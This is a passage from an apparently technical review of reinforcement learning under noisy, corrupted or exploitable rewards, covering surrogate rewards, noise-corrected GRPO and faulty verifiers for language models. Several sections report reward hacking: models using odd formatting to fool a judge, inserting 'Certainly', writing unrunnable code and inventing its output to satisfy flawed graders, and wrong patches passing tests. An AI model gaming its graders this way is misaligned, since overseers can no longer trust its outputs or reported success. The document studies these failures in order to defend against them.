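Like this algorithm, a few later methods mark individual states as corrupt because their rewards clash with their neighbours'. Nobody appears to have extended the algorithm beyond small grids. Several related methods use smoothness or look for outliers, but for other purposes.

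The closest is a training method for language models. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also assume a smooth true reward. If two answers are at most δ apart, their true rewards can differ by at most Lδ, where L is a constant. A pair of such answers whose observed rewards differ by some larger amount K must therefore include a false reward. The more often a model produces such pairs, the less accurate the observed reward is on its answers. Ackermann and colleagues measure this inaccuracy by how much worse the observed reward predicts preferences between two answers than the true reward does, and they proved that

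extra prediction loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where P is the probability that two of the model's answers form such a pair, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

During training, they subtract a penalty proportional to ‖∇J‖² instead of looking for these pairs. Here J is the model's average observed reward, and the gradient ∇J measures how steeply J changes with the model's parameters. The penalty steers training away from narrow peaks of reward and towards broad, flat ones.

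In one experiment, two small models trained on school mathematics problems, with another small language model as the judge. The judge was given the right answer, but the models trained without a penalty learned to use superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags to confuse it. The table gives their accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 1.5 billion parameters |
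|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The gradient also grew steeper as the cheating began, so it might serve as a warning sign. However, the penalty raised accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points even when a fixed rule checked the answers. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that models trained without the penalty concentrate on an easy bonus for formatting, but some of the benefit may come from more stable training.

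Their method shares the weaknesses of the 2019 algorithm. They acknowledge that distance between answers is hard to define, and that the true reward may not be smooth if only one exact answer counts as correct. The penalty might also favour a flat region of false rewards and so cause the problem it is meant to prevent, although they didn't observe this. Their proof assumes continuous actions, but a language model chooses among discrete words.

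Distance is clearer for paraphrases, since two answers with the same meaning should have nearly the same true reward. Real reward models often score them differently. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that changing the format of answers to mathematics problems could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95 to 73 per cent. They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, this training reduced the accuracy lost when the text was altered from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy on the unaltered comparisons also fell, from 70.6 to 66.4 per cent.

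Another option is to average a reward model's scores over several paraphrases of the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested this on models that score a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. Averaging made the scores more accurate and reduced contradictions but did not eliminate them.

Other methods do mark individual items, but they compare them with something other than their neighbours' rewards. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, locate each answer in a reward model's internal representation. They flag it as reward hacking if it is so far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning that fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary answers would be as far away. This can catch a whole region of false rewards, which the 2019 algorithm may miss, but it could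 also flag a good answer of an unfamiliar kind.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) look for false labels in the human comparisons used to train a reward model. They give every comparison its own correction term and penalise the total size of the corrections, so most stay at zero. A large correction indicates a label that conflicts with the reward function that best fits the rest of the data. They prove that this recovers the true reward and identifies the false labels if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. The false labels must therefore be a small minority, as with spiky corruption.

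An agent can also compare a sensor's readings with earlier readings from the same sensor. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small drone that learns how much battery power it normally uses, and later detects a faulty engine from the unusual consumption. This requires an initial period without faults, because a sensor that had been wrong from the start would appear normal.

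An agent can also use smoothness without identifying any false rewards. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) assumes that the true reward is smooth and that an adversary can falsify rewards only up to a fixed total. The agent widens its margin of error around each average reward to allow for the adversary, and narrows it as it observes more rewards.

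## Rewards flipped at random: estimating the noise and undoing it

A smoothness assumption lets an agent check a state's reward against its neighbours' rewards. If a sensor fails only some of the time, the agent can instead compare repeated readings of the same state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020, first released in 2018), Wang, Liu and Li assume that the reward channel flips each true reward to another level with fixed probabilities, independently at each step. These errors need not average to zero, so more readings alone won't remove them. But an agent that knows the probabilities can adjust its readings so that they equal the true reward on average.

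### The surrogate reward

A *confusion matrix* lists the probability of observing each reward given the true reward. Suppose the true reward is always 0 or 1, and the sensor reports a fifth of the 1s as 0s and a tenth of the 0s as 1s.

| True reward | Probability of reading 0 | Probability of reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The false-positive rate (FP) is 0.1 and the false-negative rate (FN) is 0.2. The agent replaces each reading with a *surrogate reward*, rˢ(1) for a reading of 1 and rˢ(0) for a reading of 0, chosen so that the average is correct for both true rewards:

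(1 − FN) · rˢ(1) + FN · rˢ(0) = 1,

FP · rˢ(1) + (1 − FP) · rˢ(0) = 0.

Solving the two equations gives

rˢ(1) = (1 − FP)/J and rˢ(0) = −FP/J, where J = 1 − FP − FN.

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect sensor and 0 for one whose readings carry no information. Here J is 0.7, so a reading of 1 counts as 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.286 and a reading of 0 counts as −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.143. When the true reward is 1, the corrected readings average 0.8 · 1.286 − 0.2 · 0.143 = 1. When the true reward is 0, they average 0.1 · 1.286 − 0.9 · 0.143 = 0.

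The same reasoning works for any number of reward levels. Let C be the confusion matrix, with a row for each true level, and let R be the list of levels. The surrogate rewards must satisfy C · Rˢ = R, so

Rˢ = C⁻¹ · R,

provided that C has an inverse. For example, suppose the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the sensor is perfect except that it reports a true 1 as 0 in 60 per cent of cases. The surrogates for readings of 0 and 0.5 are then 0 and 0.5, but a reading of 1 counts as 2.5, to make up for the 1s that the sensor missed. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each as a level. Narrower intervals are more accurate but require a larger matrix.

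They proved that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the correct values under the usual conditions. It may need many more samples, because the surrogate rewards vary more than the true ones. For a version of Q-learning that collects a batch of samples before each update, the number of samples grows by a factor of at most about 1/det(C)². When there are two levels, det(C) equals J. The table shows the effect when the sensor flips 0s and 1s equally often.

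| Flip rate | J | A reading of 1 counts as | A reading of 0 counts as | Factor 1/J² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | – | – | – |
| 70% | −0.4 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 6.3 |

When rewards are flipped 50 per cent of the time, the matrix has no inverse, and no number of samples is enough to recover the true rewards. A sensor that is wrong 70 per cent of the time is as useful as one wrong 30 per cent of the time, as long as the agent knows which it has.

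### Estimating the confusion matrix

Designers seldom know the flip rates, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. The agent records every reading for each state and action and takes the most common one as the true reward. It then counts the readings that differ from that reward, pooling the counts over all states and actions.

Suppose the house robot's sensor reads 1 on 80 of 100 visits to the kitchen and on 10 of 100 visits to the hall. The majority vote puts the true reward at 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. Twenty kitchen readings and ten hall readings differ from the vote, so the estimated false-negative rate is 0.2 and the estimated false-positive rate is 0.1.

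This works only if the true reward for each state and action is always the same. A kitchen that gives a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of visits, read by a perfect sensor, produces the same record as one that always gives 1, read by a sensor that flips 20 per cent of readings. The flip rates can change over time, however, and the agent's estimates can follow them if it discards old readings, as Wang and colleagues showed in a small test environment.

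### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

Wang and colleagues write that their results don't contradict the No Free Lunch theorem because they consider random noise, but randomness alone would not be enough to avoid the theorem. A second house could have the true rewards reversed, with 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the hall, and a sensor that misreports 80 per cent of the 0s and 90 per cent of the 1s. Its readings would be the same as those in the first house. An agent that is given the confusion matrix can rule out the second house, because its matrix is different. An agent that estimates the matrix rules it out by assuming that the most common reading in each room is true.

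Neither method helps the robot in the shower, where every reading is a false 1. The vote gives the shower a true reward of 1, so it finds no errors there. Pooling the shower's readings with the kitchen's then lowers the estimated false-negative rate from 0.2 to 0.1, which makes the correction wrong elsewhere too. Even with the correct matrix for the rest of the house, the robot would count every shower reading as 1.286. The kitchen has the highest possible true reward, but its corrected readings average 1, so the shower would look better.

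Wang and colleagues also consider giving every state its own confusion matrix. In the shower, the reading is always 1, whatever the true reward, so the two rows of its matrix are identical and the matrix has no inverse.

### When flips change the best policy

With two reward levels and the same flip rates everywhere, the average reading is

E[r̂] = FP + J · ṙ.

Over a fixed number of steps, every policy's average observed total is therefore its true total multiplied by J, plus the same constant. If J is posit, the ranking of policies doesn't change, and an agent that ignores the noise will still learn the best one, though more slowly. The correction doesn't speed up learning much in this case, because the surrogate reward, (r̂ − FP)/J, magnifies the noise as much as the signal.

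Correction can make a real difference in other cases:

- *The agent can end the task.* Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing a job, which ends the episode, and 0 for every step before that. With the flip rates above, finishing pays 0.8 on average and each step of delay pays 0.1. A robot that ignores the noise learns to dawdle for as long as it can.
- *There are more than two levels.* In the example with levels 0, 0.5 and 1, a true reward of 1 produces an average reading of 0.4, so the agent prefers a state worth 0.5.
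- *Flip rates differ between states.* A worthless state with a false-positive rate of 0.6 looks better than a state worth 1 with a false-negative rate of 0.5.
- *J is negative.* The agent then seeks the lowest true reward.
- *The agent weighs reward against something else,* such as a penalty for leaving a reference policy. Noise shrinks the differences in reward but not the penalty.

### Results in CartPole and Atari games

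The task in CartPole is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The true reward is 1 for every step, and an episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 200 steps. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. The table gives average scores for Q-learning and for DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network.

| Rewards flipped | Q-learning, uncorrected | Q-learning, estimated matrix | DQN, uncorrected | DQN, estimated matrix |
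|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 182 | 187 | 200 |
| 30% | 135 | 161 | 173 | 187 |
| 70% | 57 | 172 | 17 | 189 |

The agent can end an episode by dropping the pole, so the constant in the average reward matters. With 30 per cent of rewards flipped, the average reward per step is still 0.4, so balancing remains the best plan. With 70 per cent flipped, the average is −0.4, and an agent trained on the uncorrected rewards maximises them by dropping the pole at once. Averaging recent rewards without correcting them barely helped in this case (Q-learning scored 71), because it removes the variation but leaves the average at −0.4.

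The good scores with an estimated matrix at 70 per cent are harder to explain. A majority vote would give −1 as the true reward, so the estimate must have used more than a majority vote, such as the knowledge that a reading of 1 is never false in this game.

Wang and colleagues also tested PPO on Atari games. With 30 per cent noise, the estimated matrix raised the combined score across five games by 81 per cent, but about 70 per cent of that gain came from Carnival.

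| Game, 30% noise | Uncorrected | Known matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

In Seaquest, correcting rewards with the estimated matrix lowered the score from 409 to 262, while using the known matrix raised it to 728, so the problem was the estimate. An agent that sees the game as images almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so Wang and colleagues treated 32 consecutive frames as one state and took a majority vote over their rewards. If the player scores in one of those frames, the majority vote can discard the genuine reward.

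In some runs, agents with surrogate rewards learned faster than agents with the true reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added variation made the agents explore more. Most scores are averages over only three training runs, so chance may also have contributed.

### A network that predicts the true reward

The confusion-matrix method uses only the observed reward and ignores the situation in which it occurred. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, trained a neural network, the *distributional reward critic*, to use both. The network takes a state, an action and the next state, and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall in each of several intervals. The most likely interval serves as the estimate of where the true reward lies. This is still a vote among observed rewards, but the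 network pools those from similar situations, so the agent doesn't have to return to exactly the same state.

The method assumes that noise moves a reward by a whole number of intervals. Suppose the intervals are 1 wide and noise moves a true reward of 3.4 up by five intervals, to 8.4. If the critic has learned that rewards in such situations usually lie between 3 and 4, it moves the observed reward back by five intervals and recovers exactly 3.4.

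Chen and colleagues penalise the network more heavily for guesses far from the observed interval. High rewards are rare early in training, and with an ordinary loss function the network can ignore them. In one task, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, this change raised the average score from 852 to 2,127. A more general version works without being given the number of intervals. It trains several critics, each with a different number of intervals, and looks for the point where their prediction loss stops rising. In simulations, this happened at the true number.

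They tested both versions on four simulated robots, with three numbers of intervals and four noise levels. Each version scored best, or within 5 per cent of the best, in 44 of the 48 combinations. The best competing method did so in 11 or 12. Surrogate rewards did worse than uncorrected PPO on two of the robots, even with the true confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the surrogates ignore the situation and because the method includes a scaling factor that designers can't tune without seeing true rewards.

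The critic succeeded even when noise moved 70 per cent of the rewards to other intervals. A vote between two levels would fail at that rate, but with six intervals the true one still received 30 per cent of the readings, while the other five averaged 14 per cent each. The true reading has to be the most common one but need not be a majority, and the shower fails this condition too.

### GRPO and its correction

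Developers of language models now use a reinforcement learning method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and an automatic grader gives each one a reward of 0 or 1. GRPO turns the rewards into *advantages*:

advantage = (reward − group average)/(group standard deviation).

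A policy-gradient update then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) adapted surrogate rewards to both methods. Replacing the rewards is not enough for GRPO. Suppose the grader accepts two of five answers and has the flip rates above. The accepted answers then get a surrogate reward of 1.286 and the others get −0.143. But GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes any constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any change of scale, so the advantages are exactly the same as with the original rewards.

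El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation. They take the variance of the surrogate rewards in the group and subtract the part that random flips would produce:

Z = Var(rˢ) − [m · FN(1 − FN) + (1 − m) · FP(1 − FP)]/J²,

where m is the group's average surrogate reward. Z estimates the variance of the true rewards, and dividing by √Z restores the advantages to roughly the size they would have without noise. In the example, m is 0.43 and Z is 0.612 − 0.245 = 0.367.

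| Method | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, observed rewards | 1.10 | −0.73 |
| GRPO, surrogate rewards only | 1.10 | −0.73 |
| GRPO, surrogate rewards and √Z | 1.41 | −0.94 |
| Dr. GRPO, observed rewards | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Dr. GRPO, surrogate rewards | 0.86 | −0.57 |

In Dr. GRPO, noise multiplies the average update by J. The correction multiplies it by 1/J, so on average the corrected update is the one that true rewards would give.

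El Mansouri and colleagues used a single pair of flip rates for all questions, so their correction to Dr. GRPO enlarges every advantage by the same factor. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. They trained with AdamW, an optimiser whose steps depend little on the overall size of the gradients, so the weaker penalty is probably the main difference. For J = 0.7, the penalty's strength in effect falls from 0.01 to 0.007. They report no uncorrected run with the lower penalty, which would have been a useful comparison.

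### Does noise lower the final accuracy?

El Mansouri and colleagues proved that uncorrected noise lowers the accuracy that GRPO finally reaches under a KL penalty. Let p be the model's probability of answering a question correctly, p₀ the reference model's probability, and β the strength of the penalty. If each round of training finds the best possible policy for the current advantages, the next value of p is

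1/(1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−S/β)).

S is the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

- S = 1/√(p(1 − p)) without noise,
- S = J/√(F(1 − F)) with noise, where F = FP + J · p is the share of answers that the grader accepts.

The variance of the observed rewards, F(1 − F), equals J² · p(1 − p) plus the variance that the flips add. Noise therefore always reduces S, so each round and the whole process end at a lower p than they would without noise. The model still ends up better than the reference model as long as J is positive.

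The theorem does not quantify the loss. For p₀ = 0.5 and the flip rates above, a strong penalty of β = 1 gives a final accuracy of about 0.82 with noise and almost 1 without it. But with β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the formula gives more than 0.9999 in both cases, so the large losses in the experiments must have another cause. One possible cause is that real training takes a limited number of small steps and never reaches the endpoint the theorem describes. More computation may not eliminate these losses, however, since *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the accuracy gap persisted as computation increased.

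### Gains in mathematics and code

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped the verdicts of a correct grader at known rates. The models answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or harder competition problems (MATH). The table gives their accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Model and test | FP, FN | No noise | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
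| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

The correction helped in every case, but the noise hurt some models much more than others. With light noise, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction did 5 points better than the same model trained without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise. The result may also mean that larger advantages or a weaker penalty help this model with or without noise.

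For a more realistic test, they used existing reward models as graders. To estimate the flip rates, they set aside 20 per cent of the training problems, about 1,500 for GSM8K, and spoiled half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or inserting bugs. They estimated the false-positive rate as the share of spoiled solutions that the reward model accepted, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct ones that it rejected. For a sample of this size, their bound puts the error in J at no more than about 0.11, with 95 per cent confidence. The wrong answers that a model writes in training may be more convincing than the spoiled solutions, in which case the estimated false-positive rate is too low.

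| Model | Reward model | FP, FN | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow, mathematics | 22%, 32% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath, mathematics | 2%, 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow, mathematics | 22%, 32% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath, mathematics | 2%, 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral, code | 53%, 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
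| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral, code | 53%, 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gains were 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Every run used the same random seed, so the results don't directly show how much accuracy varies by chance, but one comparison gives a rough idea. Ordinary GRPO with surrogate rewards only should behave exactly like GRPO with no correction, since the advantages are the same. With the RLHFlow reward model, the two runs reached 72.8 and 76.5 per cent. El Mansouri and colleagues read the lower figure as evidence that surrogate rewards need the variance adjustment, but their theory predicts no difference between the runs. If chance can produce a gap of 3.7 points, the gains of about 2 points for Qwen3-0.6B in mathematics are weak evidence, though the gain of 6.7 points is harder to attribute to chance.

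The main experiments also omitted *clipping*, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. In a short test on Llama-3.2-1B with noise rates of 10 and 20 per cent, clipping alone raised accuracy from 51.3 to 57.0 per cent, almost as much as the correction alone (58.0 per cent). Using both gave 61.0 per cent. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that part of the apparent harm from noise may come from the training set-up.

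### Errors that are not random

These corrections assume that the grader errs at random, with the same probabilities for every answer. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested part of this assumption on 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-1.5B. Within a group, the grader's errors had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight answers equivalent to only about 1.7 answers with independent errors. The correlation was strong for answers containing roots or intervals and close to zero for answers with units. Xin cautions that some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

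A grader that rejects a correct form of answer tends to reject every answer in the group that uses that form. If it rejects all eight answers in a group, their surrogate rewards are all −0.143, so their advantages are zero and the correction has no differences to enlarge.

A wrong answer key causes worse errors than random flips. If the right answer to a problem is 15 but the key lists 12, the grader rejects 15 and accepts 12 on every attempt. GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same question, so correct keys for other questions can't offset the error. A correction based on average flip rates only strengthens the push towards 12.

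Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a related correction on such errors. Cai and colleagues proposed this correction in 2025, and it needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that this rate can be estimated during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers, and that this kind of correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders. Zhu and Kang gave half of their mathematics problems wrong answer keys, taken from the trained model's own mistakes, and supplied the method with the true noise rates. The correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO.

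The result was similar for real errors in a dataset of database queries, where Zhu and Kang found and fixed 372 faulty entries out of 600. Models trained on the faulty data with the noise correction were still 5 to 16 per cent less accurate than models trained on the fixed data. On one model, the noise correction did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

What the model learns can also change the flip rates. If it finds a kind of wrong answer that the grader always accepts, it will produce such answers more often, and the false-positive rate measured before training will be too low. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

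## Language models trained against automatic graders that make mistakes

Developers often use GRPO to train language models on mathematics and code, where a program can check answers with little compute and supply the rewards. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One training run can involve more than 100,000 graded answers, which makes the method the largest practical test of whether reward errors are random or follow patterns that a model can learn.

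### How often graders are wrong

A mathematics checker extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a correct one written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. In another audit, 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Accuracy depends heavily on the settings, and four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of answers mathematically identical to the key. Some checkers also consistently accept certain wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

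Code graders run a program on a set of tests. They mostly err by accepting incorrect programs, because a few tests can't cover every input. An automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests in 28.5 per cent of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Better tests are hard to produce automatically. When language models wrote tests to close these gaps, 61.9 per cent of the tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

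Learned judges also tend to accept wrong answers too often. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Its Youden's index, J, was therefore 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 ≈ 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based checker. Some judges also accept responses with no content, such as single symbols and stock openings. These raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o, both models from 2024.

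### Right and wrong answers in competition

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how much random error this kind of training can tolerate. They treat the possible answers to a question as a handful of competing approaches, some right and some wrong. As in natural selection, training makes approaches with above-average reward more common and those with below-average reward less common. They assume the grader flips its verdicts at random, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right.

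Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. With one right approach and one wrong one, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. The same holds with many approaches, although the most common right approach then tends to crowd out the other right ones. A model that never produces a right answer can't learn one this way.

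Suppose a grader accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, so J is 0.7. If half of the model's answers are right, the grader accepts 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 55 per cent of all its answers, and σ is about 0.50. J/σ is then about 1.4, compared with 2 for a perfect grader, so the model learns about 70 per cent as fast.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", and estimate that training with a grader whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. Their equation supports that estimate only while the model gets about half of its answers right. Once the model gets 99 per cent right, the example grader slows learning to 23 per cent of full speed, because most of its rejections are now mistakes. Reaching one wrong answer in 10,000 would take about 20 times as long as with a perfect grader.

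They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts of the test suites at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of 594 problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
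|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The collapse was surprisingly fast for a J of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest the model may have started writing answers that exceeded the length limit. Such answers automatically receive a reward of 0, even when they are right, which would lower J further.

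Of the two graders with a J of 0.3, the one with only false positives led to worse results than the one with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their analysis of the last stage of training, but by that analysis the grader with only false positives should have done better. Their equation explains the result better when applied to the start of training. With 12.8 per cent of answers right, J/σ is 1.56 for the grader with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. The equation is still a rough guide, since it gives the grader with a J of 0.7 about the same starting speed as the grader with only false negatives, yet the run with a J of 0.7 gained nearly twice as much.

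Gupta and Joshi also describe results that don't fit the theory. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of verdicts were flipped, although J was 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the reason. Qwen may have been trained on the test problems, since it could complete 54.6 per cent of them when given only the first 60 per cent of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8 per cent. Clipping may also strengthen useful behaviours the model already has.

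### Does the penalty explain the conflicting theorems?

El Mansouri and colleagues proved that random errors lower the accuracy a model finally reaches, whereas in the equation above accuracy reaches 100 per cent for any J above zero. The results differ because El Mansouri and colleagues include a KL penalty. When Rad and colleagues add such a penalty to their equation, accuracy settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty, so accuracy settles at a lower level.

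The table applies their balance condition to the example grader with a J of 0.7 and a reference model that gets half of its answers right.

| Strength of the penalty relative to the reward | Final accuracy, perfect grader | Final accuracy, J = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 98.2% |

As the penalty shrinks towards zero, both columns approach 100 per cent, so the theorems are consistent with each other.

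But the penalty does not explain the losses in the experiments. It was too weak to matter in El Mansouri and colleagues' runs. Rad and colleagues trained without one, and their noisy runs with a positive J still finished 2 to 6 points below the run with a perfect grader. They acknowledge that these runs were too short to show where accuracy would settle.

### Graders that get worse as the model improves

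A grader's J before training may also be a poor guide to its J later. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had language models judge answers from 15 other models without seeing the right answer. The judges caught fewer of a model's wrong answers the stronger that model was. The trend held for different prompts and for a judge with 235 billion parameters.

Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers such a judge caught fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the answering models got stronger, so its false-positive rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent. If the judge rejected 20 per cent of right answers however strong the model was, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03, and under Rad and colleagues' theory, training would start to make the model worse. These figures compare separate models, though, and nobody has directly measured whether the decline occurs as one model improves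 during reinforcement learning. The decline may also be smaller for graders that have an answer key.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested grading errors that depend on what the model writes in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and built specific mistakes into the grader. One version accepted any answer containing the word "python", another accepted any containing "Certainly", and a third accepted any result within 10 per cent of the correct one. They compared these with randomly flipped grades, and measured accuracy on 500 new sums after 500 training steps.

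| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
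| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly just delayed learning. So did rejecting right answers that shared a particular feature, because the models learned to avoid that feature. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both went on to learn arithmetic.

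Wrong acceptances that followed a pattern did lasting damage. With the 10 per cent tolerance, the models soon learned to get close to the right result. By about step 50 the grader accepted almost everything they wrote, so the rewards no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones and accuracy stopped improving. With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. With "python", they began writing code they couldn't run and inventing its output.

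To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern as the average advantage, calculated from true rewards, of the answers that contain it. If two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A word that appears only in the right answers then has a conditional advantage of +1, and one that appears only in the wrong answers has −1.

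They then trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a grader that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of these runs show how the outcome depends on the conditional advantage and on how common the phrase was before training.

| Phrase | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
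| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with right answers became more common as right answers did, and accuracy levelled off too early. A phrase associated with wrong answers could disappear if it was rare at first, as "let me verify" did. But "reason step by", which was about twice as common, came to dominate the model's output, and it ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering.

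### Why the error rate did not predict the damage

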